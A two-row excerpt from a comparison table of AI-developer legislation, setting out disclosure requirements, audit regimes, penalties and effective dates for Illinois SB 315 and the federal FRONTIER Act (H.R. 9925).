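| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California, with machine-readable summaries | The public, which also gets redacted audits | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million, in the May text | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
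| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Six facts, any substantial modification and four items on risk | The public; the Under Secretary also gets unredacted copies | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | Not passed |
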